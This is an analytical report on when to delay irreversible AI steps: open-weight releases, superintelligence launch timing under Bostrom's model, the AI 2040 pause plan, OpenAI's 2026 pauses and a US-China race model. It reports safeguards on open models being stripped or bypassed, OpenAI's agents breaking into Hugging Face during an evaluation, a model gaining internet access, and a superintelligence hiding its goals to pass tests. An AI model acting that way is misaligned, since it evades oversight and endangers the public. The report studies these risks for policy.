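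Governments can fund research on alternatives to today's AI so that there is something to switch to. Gans shows that the case for doing so does not always hold, because more research on the leading technology can also protect society if it makes the technology useful enough to be worth keeping despite its harms. This is an argument for accepting the loss L instead of incurring R, and it fails if the harm grows with the capability, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

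In a commentary adapted from a lecture, Gans (2024) argues for changing institutions and infrastructure to make AI adoption more reversible. The easier adoption is to reverse, the less reason there is to delay it, so a government can spend money on reversibility instead of waiting. For example, a bank could keep enough staff who can judge loans without an AI model, but it would have to pay them every year and might never need them.

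## Publishing the weights of an AI model

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because it ran the model on its own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, because it cannot find or delete the copies people make. Open-weight models "come with no undo button", according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.

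Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training works by changing the weights, so people who have the weights can undo it quickly and cheaply. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, already offers thousands of altered versions without safeguards. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to their own work. Licences are hard to enforce. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

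A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends all of these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. A company that keeps its weights private can still publish them later. The reversal cost R of publication is effectively infinite, so the waiting rule becomes c < q × L.

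Copies of a released model last indefinitely, but the danger they add may fade. In 2025, AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* noted that halting downloads slows a model's spread, and that a safer replacement can help make the old model obsolete. Defenders also repair the software flaws that a model can exploit.

### How developers have bought time

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its day, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It immediately published the smallest of four versions, then larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI wanted to find out whether people misused the smaller versions and whether anyone could reliably recognise machine-written text. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its detector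 caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, but OpenAI thought the detector was too unreliable to use alone.

The delay left outside researchers without the full model for nine months. The last part of the wait gave little protection, because in August two recent graduates published their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Nothing OpenAI learned changed its plan, but that doesn't show the wait was a mistake, because waiting can be worthwhile even when the chance of bad news is small.

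In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of its next open-weight language model, gpt-oss, which was almost ready, to run more safety tests. It mainly wanted to find out how dangerous the model could become if someone deliberately misused it, so it trained versions of gpt-oss to carry out malicious tasks. OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones and published the weights on 5 August, roughly three weeks late. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since, so OpenAI was right to test the model without them. They also report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

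The three weeks therefore cost OpenAI's would-be users little, and would have protected the public only briefly if the tests had gone badly.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) sets out a different kind of staged release. Each stage of GPT-2 was itself an irrevocable publication, though of a weaker model. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, proposes to widen access to one model step by step and to publish its weights last, if at all:

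- Vetted defenders use the model first, to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.
- They can then adapt it on the company's computers, to build tools that detect and block attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers examine its inner workings, to find out how it fails and how dangerous it could become.
- The public gets monitored access, which shows how people try to misuse it.

At each of these stages the company can still revoke access. People can therefore learn by doing before anyone takes the irreversible step.

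Thinking Machines has also published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It tested them itself, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and trained versions that comply with harmful requests. Even those versions gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons beyond what people could already get from downloadable models. The policy does not estimate the cost of delay, though it says the stages must move quickly enough that what defenders learn stays relevant. The company sells a service for adapting models on its computers, so waiting probably costs it less than it would cost a developer with nothing to sell in the meantime. The company has not yet decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage or stop it.

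In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for only two weeks while selected partners tested the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.ai fixed the length of the delay in advance, which suggests that it wanted the tests more to improve the safeguards than to decide whether to publish. If no result could have stopped publication, q was zero for that decision.

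The improved safeguards also offered little protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai that keeps its weights private. Z.ai's partners may still have gained from the two weeks, because defenders can use such a model to find and fix flaws. Z.ai credits its GLM models with finding more than 2,400 flaws.

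Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April had given defenders a longer head start. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone five months later. In those five months, defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. That number overstates how much safer users became, because finding a flaw is easier than getting every user to install the fix. But the gain did not depend on learning anything that changed a decision about release. As with Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, time spent reducing the harm has value apart from q.

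### What withholding costs

Some uses of AI require access to the model's weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. AISI adds that with open weights, users can keep their data private and build on a model that no provider will change or retire.

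Publishing weights also helps safety research. Outsiders learned how shallow many safeguards are by studying open weights. Axios reported that when Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026, the leading American models refused to help, so the company used Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. A developer can instead give vetted researchers private access, as Thinking Machines proposes, but then the developer decides whose research goes ahead.

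Openness also matters for competition. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model scored three points below the best closed one on a common index and cost 60 percent as much. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026), who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, warns that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy would protect them from competition without necessarily making anyone safer. If customers build their work around a few providers and expertise gathers there too, closed access can create lock-in. Publishing the weights years later might not bring back the firms and researchers who had given up.

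That lasting loss belongs in c, as the lost beet harvests did. A month's delay adds little to the loss, but permanent secrecy could add a lot. The loss also depends on which model a company withholds. The cassava model fits on a phone and could not run a cyberattack, so delaying the most capable models would not take it away from farmers. Nobody has a good estimate of the total benefit. Özcan and colleagues can only infer it from related studies, such as a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy.

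### What one more model adds

Thinking Machines judged Inkling mainly by whether it would add to the danger from models already in circulation. According to this marginal-risk argument, withholding a model protects hardly anybody if attackers can already download an equally capable one. The comparison has to include how easy the model is to use. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities more accessible.

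Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline for such a comparison keeps changing. Suppose ten developers each publish a model 5 percent more dangerous than the last. Each can truthfully say that its model adds little danger, yet the tenth is 63 percent more dangerous than the model that came before the first. Developers also make this judgment themselves, so one company may publish a model with hardly any tests even though another considers a similar model too dangerous to publish.

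*Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered system with common standards, in which developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be controlled. More capable models would face stricter conditions, and eventually some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Buytaert instead puts the burden of proof on governments, arguing that they should block publication only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. These positions differ most when evidence is thin, which is also when a short delay is most likely to be useful. A tiered system could require that delay without deciding in advance whether the weights will be published.

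An equally capable open model may also appear soon after a developer decides to withhold its own model's weights. The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how soon. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag had been 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The real lag could be longer, because companies may reach a given level privately before they release anything.

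Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than they do overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months before. In July, AISI had found a lag of four to seven months for earlier open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found a lag of about four months for one of those models in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

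How GLM-5.3 compares with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 depends partly on the task. In Z.ai's own tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos 5 at finding flaws but scored 54 percent to Mythos 5's 78 percent at turning them into working attacks.

A July 2026 newsletter on Lawfare concluded that efforts to keep dangerous models from bad actors cannot succeed, and that governments should put more effort into cybersecurity. That work takes time, however, and a few months' lag gives defenders some. The lag also limits what any one developer can preserve by not publishing, because publishing, though irreversible, makes a difference only until somebody else publishes an equal model.

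### Dependence on models already published

Companies that build on a published model can come to depend on it. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the U.S. House's Homeland Security Committee (2026) and Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party issued a report on American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. Firms adopt these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the chairs' warning that once the models are established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

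The evidence for that claim comes from hardware. Small American phone carriers kept buying equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE after a House committee warned against it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. In their foreword, the chairs predict that AI will follow the same pattern, but they say only that replacing models adapted from Chinese ones "can take months of work".

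The companies' own evidence also suggests that replacing Chinese models would take months at most. DoorDash, the food delivery firm, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It estimated that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system would take six months, and that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb uses customised Chinese models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, but volume alone does not show that a model is hard to replace.

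Removing the models from the whole economy would more plausibly take years, because people would first have to find them. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from China's Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. Models can pass from product to product under new names in this way. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a record of which models a product contains. This record would make removal easier if anyone later chose to do it, so it is worth having even if the estimate of years is wrong.

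A developer can never take back a published model, but a firm using it may be able to replace it in months. The firm also depends less on its supplier than a customer of a closed service does, because it can keep using its copy whatever the developer does, though it may lose access to better versions. The House Homeland Security Committee report notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

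This dependence is another reason for an American developer not to delay release. While the developer withholds the weights of a good model, firms that want an open model will probably choose a Chinese one. The chairs themselves call for American alternatives.

### Two releases under the waiting rule

Suppose one developer has a model that matches existing open models, and another has one that far exceeds them. Each thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its model is dangerous, and can either publish now or first spend a month on tests that would show whether it is. In five months, other developers will have published a model better than the first and equal to the second, and neither decision will matter after that. These numbers are illustrative.

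| | Matches existing open models | Far exceeds them |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of publication, per month | $2 million | $20 million |
| Added damage if dangerous, per month | $4 million | $200 million |
| Cost of a month's delay, c | $2 million | $20 million |
| Loss avoided if the tests find danger, L | $12 million | $920 million |
| q × L, with q = 5% | $0.6 million | $46 million |
| Better choice | Publish now | Wait a month |

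L is five months of damage minus the four further months of benefits that the developer gives up by keeping a dangerous model private. For the second model, L is 5 × 200 − 4 × 20 = 920.

The benefits in the first column are modest, as is the damage. If an equal model is already public, most users can do without another, so the marginal-risk argument also means that delay does less harm. Publishing at once is still better in this case, because a month of tests would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were above about 17 percent. For the second model, a chance of just over 2 percent would be enough.

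The result for the second model depends on how soon somebody else publishes an equal one. If that happens in three months, q × L is $28 million and the month of tests is still worthwhile. If it happens in two, q × L falls to $19 million, slightly less than the cost of delay, and the developer should publish without waiting. A rival abroad can shorten this time without the developer's consent. The lags that Raschka and Barry measured are longer than two months, which favours testing a model as good as the best closed models before publishing it, if the other numbers are roughly right.

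The damage is the least certain of them. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model made catastrophic harm much easier. But according to the House chairs, an attacker used a tool running on a DeepSeek model that autumn to breach several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, so lesser harm has already occurred.

A developer can lower c by serving the model over the internet during the tests, because most customers then get most of the benefit. Defenders can also use the model that month to repair flaws before a rival publishes a similar one, which reduces the damage even if the tests miss the danger.

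The developer should not wait indefinitely. Suppose the first month's tests find no danger, but there is still a 1 percent chance that a second month would reveal one. With four months left before an equal model appears, L is $740 million and q × L is $7.4 million. That is less than the $20 million another month would still cost, so the developer should publish.

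## Delaying superintelligence

The developer of a powerful open-weight model usually has little reason to wait more than a month or two before releasing it, because somebody else will soon publish an equally capable one. But some researchers want to delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, by ten years or more. They argue that a launch may be impossible to undo, and that research during the delay could make superintelligence much safer.

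OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because users noticed what was wrong with it and the model had no means of resisting. In the July 2026 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo explains why neither may be true of superintelligence. A very capable system with the wrong goals might recognise this and hide its goals until it no longer needed to. Its makers would then discover their mistake too late to correct it. In the waiting rule, the reversal cost R would be infinite, and the loss L could include everyone's life.

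### A plan to wait until 2040

In July 2026, Kokotajlo and five colleagues at the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published *AI 2040*, a plan for how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and gives something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

Under the plan, governments would forbid companies from letting AI systems rapidly improve AI on their own. Companies would publish how they train their models ("everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look*). Outsiders could then check the work, and other firms and countries could catch up. AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s, when it would outperform top human experts. It would then stay at that level while researchers worked out how to make more capable AI safe. If they failed, the pause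 could continue indefinitely.

The plan is also meant to limit the damage if the agreement collapses. After ten years of building new data centres, a country that broke the deal could build superintelligence faster than it could have in 2030. The United States would therefore put its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its new ones in Canada, so that each country could destroy its own before the other seized them.

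People would still get many of the benefits of AI during the delay. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85 percent in one year in the early 2030s, and by 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs, while the rest live well on a dividend. This makes the loss from delay, c, much smaller than if all AI progress stopped.

Kokotajlo argues that a few months would not be enough, because researchers may have to abandon a design and start again more than once on the way to superintelligence, and because safety may slow development. He doubts that human researchers alone could finish the work in ten years, but thinks that a very large number of trustworthy expert-level AI systems might do it in a few years. Much of what researchers need to learn therefore depends on building more capable AI first.

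*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than what researchers do with it. A long pause before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would have taught them little that applies to those models. The co-author's personal guess is that the chance of a great future is 95 percent after ten years of the plan done well, 50 percent after ten years of crude limits on computing power, and 20 percent with no slowdown. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even under the plan.

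### What delay costs people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) estimates how much people alive today would lose if superintelligence were delayed. Bostrom helped make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, but here he compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure ageing and most diseases.

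People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, the average would be about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence now has probability x of killing everyone at once and otherwise provides that medicine, the average is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 when x is below about 97 percent.

The 97 percent threshold is only the level of risk below which a launch would raise life expectancy, and it depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If the increase were only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 percent. Bostrom agreed in an online discussion that the 1,400 figure was somewhat arbitrary, and warned against reading 97 percent as an acceptable risk.

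It also compares acting now only with never acting, as a conventional study of the Hells Canyon dam would. People who can instead launch after more safety research should accept much less risk.

### When to launch

Suppose launching superintelligence today has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and research cuts this risk by 10 percent a year, to 45 percent after one year and 40.5 percent after two. Launching today gives a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, which adds 70 years of life expectancy.

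Some people would also die during the year of waiting. If people have an average of 40 years left, their yearly chance of dying is one in 40, or 2.5 percent. Those who die lose a prospect worth 700 years, an average loss of 17.5 years per person. People also live through the year of waiting, so the net loss is about 16.5 years. Since this is far less than the 70 years gained by waiting, they should wait.

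As the risk falls, each further year of research removes less of it, and the prospect that people might die without reaching becomes more valuable. The gain and the cost are equal when the risk reaches

m(1 − T0/T1) / (g + m).

Here m is the yearly chance of dying before launch, T0 and T1 are remaining life without and with superintelligence, and g is the rate at which the risk falls. With m = 0.025 and g = 0.1, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, which takes about nine and a half years if it starts at 50 percent. In his appendix, Bostrom converts a fall of 10 percent a year into a continuous rate of 0.105 and gets nearly the same answer, a launch after 9.4 years at a risk of 18.6 percent. Life expectancy rises from 700 years to about 910, even though a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch.

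The table gives the optimal delays, in years, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The first figure in each cell is calculated with all years of life weighted equally, and the second with later years discounted at 3 percent a year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now / now | now / now | now / never | now / never |
| 1% | now / now | now / now | now / 29.1 | 14.3 / 75.8 |
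| 10% | now / now | 0.7 / 2.6 | 9.4 / 11.3 | 13.8 / 15.8 |
| 50% | 0.6 / 0.6 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 3.9 / 3.9 | 4.6 / 4.6 |
| 90% | 0.7 / 0.7 | 1.3 / 1.3 | 1.7 / 1.7 | 1.9 / 1.9 |

Long waits make sense when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. If it falls very fast, a short wait provides most of the benefit, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting helps little.

Discounting matters most when research is slow. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, compared with 18 for a life expectancy of 40. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. So if safety research stalled with the risk at 50 percent, people who did not discount the future should launch at once, but people who discounted it at 3 percent should never launch. The AI Futures Project's plan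 would also keep the pause in place. If life after launch is much better as well as longer, discounting also gives a reason to launch sooner, because impatient people want to reach that life earlier. If each year after launch is worth twice as much as a year now, the wait in the worked case falls from 11.3 years to 6.7.

The constant death rate of 2.5 percent probably makes a short delay look worse than it is. That rate gives the right average remaining life, but the actual death rate is only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, or 170,000 people a day, because many people are young and will mostly die decades from now. The best launch date depends on the death rate around that time. If that rate is 1 percent a year, the same reasoning puts the best launch date about 17 years away, when the risk is about 8 percent.

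People of different ages should also want different launch dates. In the worked example, someone with ten years left to live should want a launch within a few months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would favour an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have less to lose and cannot wait as long.

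Bostrom's method can also support delay. The plan's co-author thinks ten well-managed years would raise the chance of a great future from 20 percent to 95 percent. If every other outcome counted as death, the risk would fall from 80 percent to 5 percent, a relative decline of about 24 percent a year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best wait would then be about eight years, close to the ten in the plan. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous a launch would be today and how quickly research could make it safer.

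### If people could switch the AI off

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers an AI that raises economic growth but has a constant chance of causing extinction each year it runs. A planner chooses how long to run it before switching it off, and should stop when the growth rate equals the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption.

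In Jones's main example, the AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, and a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption. If relative risk aversion γ is 1, the planner should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the planner should stop after less than five years, with a total risk of about 4 percent. When γ is higher, people have less reason to risk their lives for extra consumption. Bostrom notes that people in this model should tolerate far more risk if the AI also lowers mortality.

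Jones's planner can end the danger at any time by switching the AI off, so a short trial carries only a small risk, and Jones asks when to stop. Bostrom asks when to start, because people who cannot switch off a superintelligence take on the whole risk when they launch it.

### Reaching the capability quickly and pausing late

Safety research may progress faster once there is a system to study. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time before anyone can build a superintelligence and a pause between building it and deploying it widely. In one scenario, the capability already exists and researchers reduce the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the following year, and 5 percent for the next five years. If the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which ends when progress slows to 5 percent a year.

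In another scenario, the capability would normally take ten years to develop, but people can speed this up. With the same starting risks, they should build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it, 8.7 years before they could otherwise have built it. Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The AI Futures Project also wants researchers to do much of their safety work on advanced systems, but it would stop at expert-level AI and stay there for years. Bostrom's faster route assumes that a system is harmless until someone deploys it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any public release. A developer that rushes to build a superintelligence may therefore take some of the risk before the pause that is meant to reduce it. The assumed rates are also guesses. If the first four months with a finished system brought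 no burst of progress, there would be much less reason to hurry towards it.

### Learning how large the risk is

In the worked case, the risk falls along a known path, so people can choose the launch date today and will learn nothing that changes it. In Traeger's terms, launching now has a net present value of 700 − 40 = 660 years of life. The simple option value, which is the gain from being free to launch later without new information, is 910 − 40 = 870 years. Waiting is therefore better, even though the quasi-option value is zero because no new information arrives.

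Progress on safety lowers c, as it did under Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, but q stays at zero. While the risk is above 19 percent, c is negative, because the coming year's research helps people more than the delay harms them. At the planned launch date c is zero, so even a small chance of useful news justifies waiting a little longer.

Two years after that date, the risk would be 15 percent and another year's delay would reduce life expectancy by about 6.5 years. Suppose that finding and fixing a fatal flaw would give people an average of 800 more years. Tests during that year would then be worth waiting for if they had more than about a 0.8 percent chance of finding such a flaw. The launch could also be brought forward if tests showed early on that the system was safer than expected.

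Bostrom adds such tests to a later model. The planner begins by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, a test gives a pass or a fail, and the planner decides whether to launch or keep working. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it brings the launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the risk at launch rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. People are better off in both cases because the planner can launch the safer systems sooner and hold back the more dangerous ones.

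Across eight scenarios, testing raises expected utility by between 0.06 and 3.6 percent. In all of them, waiting is the better first move with or without tests, so this gain is the quasi-option value. The gain is small partly because Bostrom assumes that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. Better tests would be worth more, but a system that hid its goals, as Kokotajlo fears, might still pass them. In that case, a long delay would be useful mainly for the research done in the meantime, and q would be low even with frequent testing.

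Tests are also useless if nobody acts on the results. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the AI Futures Project's plan explains in detail how governments would track computing power but gives them no procedures for making decisions. Without such procedures, governments might go ahead despite a failed test, or continue a pause that good results had made unnecessary.

### People the calculation leaves out

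In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people now alive, after years of arguing that future generations matter. He adds that Bostrom measures people's well-being but largely ignores what they want, and that most people would not accept even a small risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life. Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He also suspects that Bostrom's caveats let him disown a conclusion that readers, including policymakers, will take from the paper.

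Bostrom answered similar criticisms in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He does not endorse the focus on existing people as a complete moral view, but thinks it is useful to work out what one view implies before combining it with others. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. When a commenter objected that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that the patient still decides, and that an analysis of the risks can inform the decision.

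The paper says it does not support any particular policy. Surgery endangers only the patient, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence would also kill people who had refused it and prevent all future generations from existing. Bostrom's reply about consent therefore does not show who could agree to a launch on everyone's behalf.

Even a modest concern for future people changes the result. One commenter reran the basic model for people who would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19 percent to 6. (The same commenter found a mistake in Bostrom's table of waits. For a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the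 formula gives 31.4 years, and the table has 14.3.)

If only humanity's survival mattered, deaths during the wait would not count, and the downside of delay would be the risk that another disaster ends humanity first. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, people in the worked case should wait until the risk from superintelligence falls to about 1 percent, which takes nearly 40 years. Bostrom's earlier work similarly concluded that very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

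Other commenters pointed out that better medicine could also extend life, so fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait, although he notes that progress against ageing has been slow. In his first late-pause scenario, with a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years if ordinary medicine has already cut mortality to one death per 1,400 people a year. Expert-level AI might help develop such medicine, which would strengthen the case for the AI Futures Project's plan. Commenters also worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude. The basic model leaves these out, and including them would favour more caution.

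### When a temporary pause becomes permanent

Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium may become a permanent ban, or that governments may keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. Each time the launch date arrives, people may want to wait a little longer. The people in charge may also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, because by the time they grow old and would rather launch, younger people with decades left to live may have replaced them.

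In the basic model, steady progress prevents endless delay. The risk keeps falling towards the 19 percent threshold, and later generations with the same life expectancy would use that threshold too. Endless delay becomes possible if people change their minds as the date approaches, or if research stops making progress.

If there is a 2 percent chance each year that the pause will become a permanent ban, the best launch date changes as much as it would if yearly mortality rose by 2 percentage points. In the worked case, the best time to launch is then after about five years instead of nine and a half, at a risk of about 29 percent.

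The chance that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. If the leading company pauses to work on safety, the pause can last only until a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if a political movement against AI brings it about. Bostrom thinks a strictly enforced global ban would be the most likely to become permanent, because nobody could continue the work elsewhere.

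The plan's co-author is more worried that an agreement would end too soon, and cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. A failed slowdown could leave the world worse off than if none had been tried, because companies might by then have much more computing power and voters might be less willing to support another pause. For the same reasons, the co-author thinks a slowdown that comes too early, or that governments manage badly, could do more harm than good.

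Later generations could lift a permanent ban on superintelligence, at least if the institutions enforcing it had not created a lock-in, but nobody could reverse an extinction caused by a failed launch. For most people now alive, though, a ban that lasted 80 years would be as bad as a permanent one. This asymmetry is therefore a strong argument for delay only if the interests of future generations count.

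### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's halts in 2026 were much shorter. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. After a research model later gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also began to require one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before its release.

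OpenAI's September pause followed a specific failure that the company could investigate and repair. It is an example of learning by doing, since the failure came to light while the company was working with the model. The pause did not need an international agreement and did not become permanent.

On Bostrom's figures, if a halt postponed a successful launch by the same 11 days, about 1.9 million people would die in the meantime. But if the risk at launch is 20 percent, the delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers that risk to 19.94 percent, which better containment could plausibly do. The two pauses are weak evidence about whether ten years would be enough to make superintelligence safe, because a company can cut off a model's internet access without knowing how to give it the right goals.

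## The race between the United States and China, where a rival can end the wait

Bostrom's formula for the best date to launch superintelligence assumes that one decision-maker can set the date for everybody. Arrow, Fisher and Henry made the same assumption about land. Their planner can leave a canyon alone this year and choose again next year because nobody else can build there. At Hells Canyon this was true only because both would-be builders needed a licence, and no authority can make the United States and China wait in that way.

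### The waiting rule with a rival

In the dam example, waiting costs c = 5 and brings an expected gain of q × L = 6. Suppose there is also a chance s that somebody else builds the dam before the news arrives. The planner has then given up the 5 and can no longer use the news. The planner may also be worse off than if it had built the dam itself, because the rival keeps the income. If that extra loss is K, waiting pays if

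c + sK < (1 − s) × q × L.

If K is zero, waiting is still worthwhile when s is 0.1, because the right-hand side is 5.4. When s is 0.2, the right-hand side falls to 4.8 and the planner should build. The break-even chance is one in six. If the rival would keep everything the dam yields in the second period, K is 10 and the break-even chance falls to one in sixteen.

A larger avoidable loss makes the case for waiting much stronger. If L were 200 instead of 20, with K still at 10, the planner should wait unless the rival had more than a 79 percent chance of building first.

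Unlike q, s depends on what the rival decides, and the rival is making the same calculation. Both sides can wait if each is confident that the other will, but both will hurry if each expects the other to build, even though the canyon and the costs are the same.

### Why both sides might deploy

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental work a person can. The state that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I that it cannot recover. With probability π the AI does what its makers intended and is worth V, of which the other state, the follower, gets a share S. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. More time for safety research raises π, though by less and less. The expected payoffs are:

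leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Tan expects S to be close to zero, because the winner would dominate the loser in every field.

With the invented values V = 100, I = 10, π = 0.5, D = 200 and S = 0, the leader's expected payoff is 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, and the follower's is −100. A state therefore expects to lose by deploying first, but to lose more if the other state does. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the payoffs would be −160 and −200, and going first would still be better by 40, because both payoffs include the same expected cost of catastrophe.

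With these numbers, a state deploys as soon as V exceeds 20, which is I / [(1 − 2S)π], if it fears its rival. Deploying has a positive expected value only if V exceeds 220, and a planner who counted both states' losses would wait until V reached 420. Tan calls the range from 20 to 220 the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe (a larger D) widens this region because it raises the top of the range and does not change the bottom.

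Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike expects to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to attack. In the AGI race, waiting does not protect a state from its rival's mistake.

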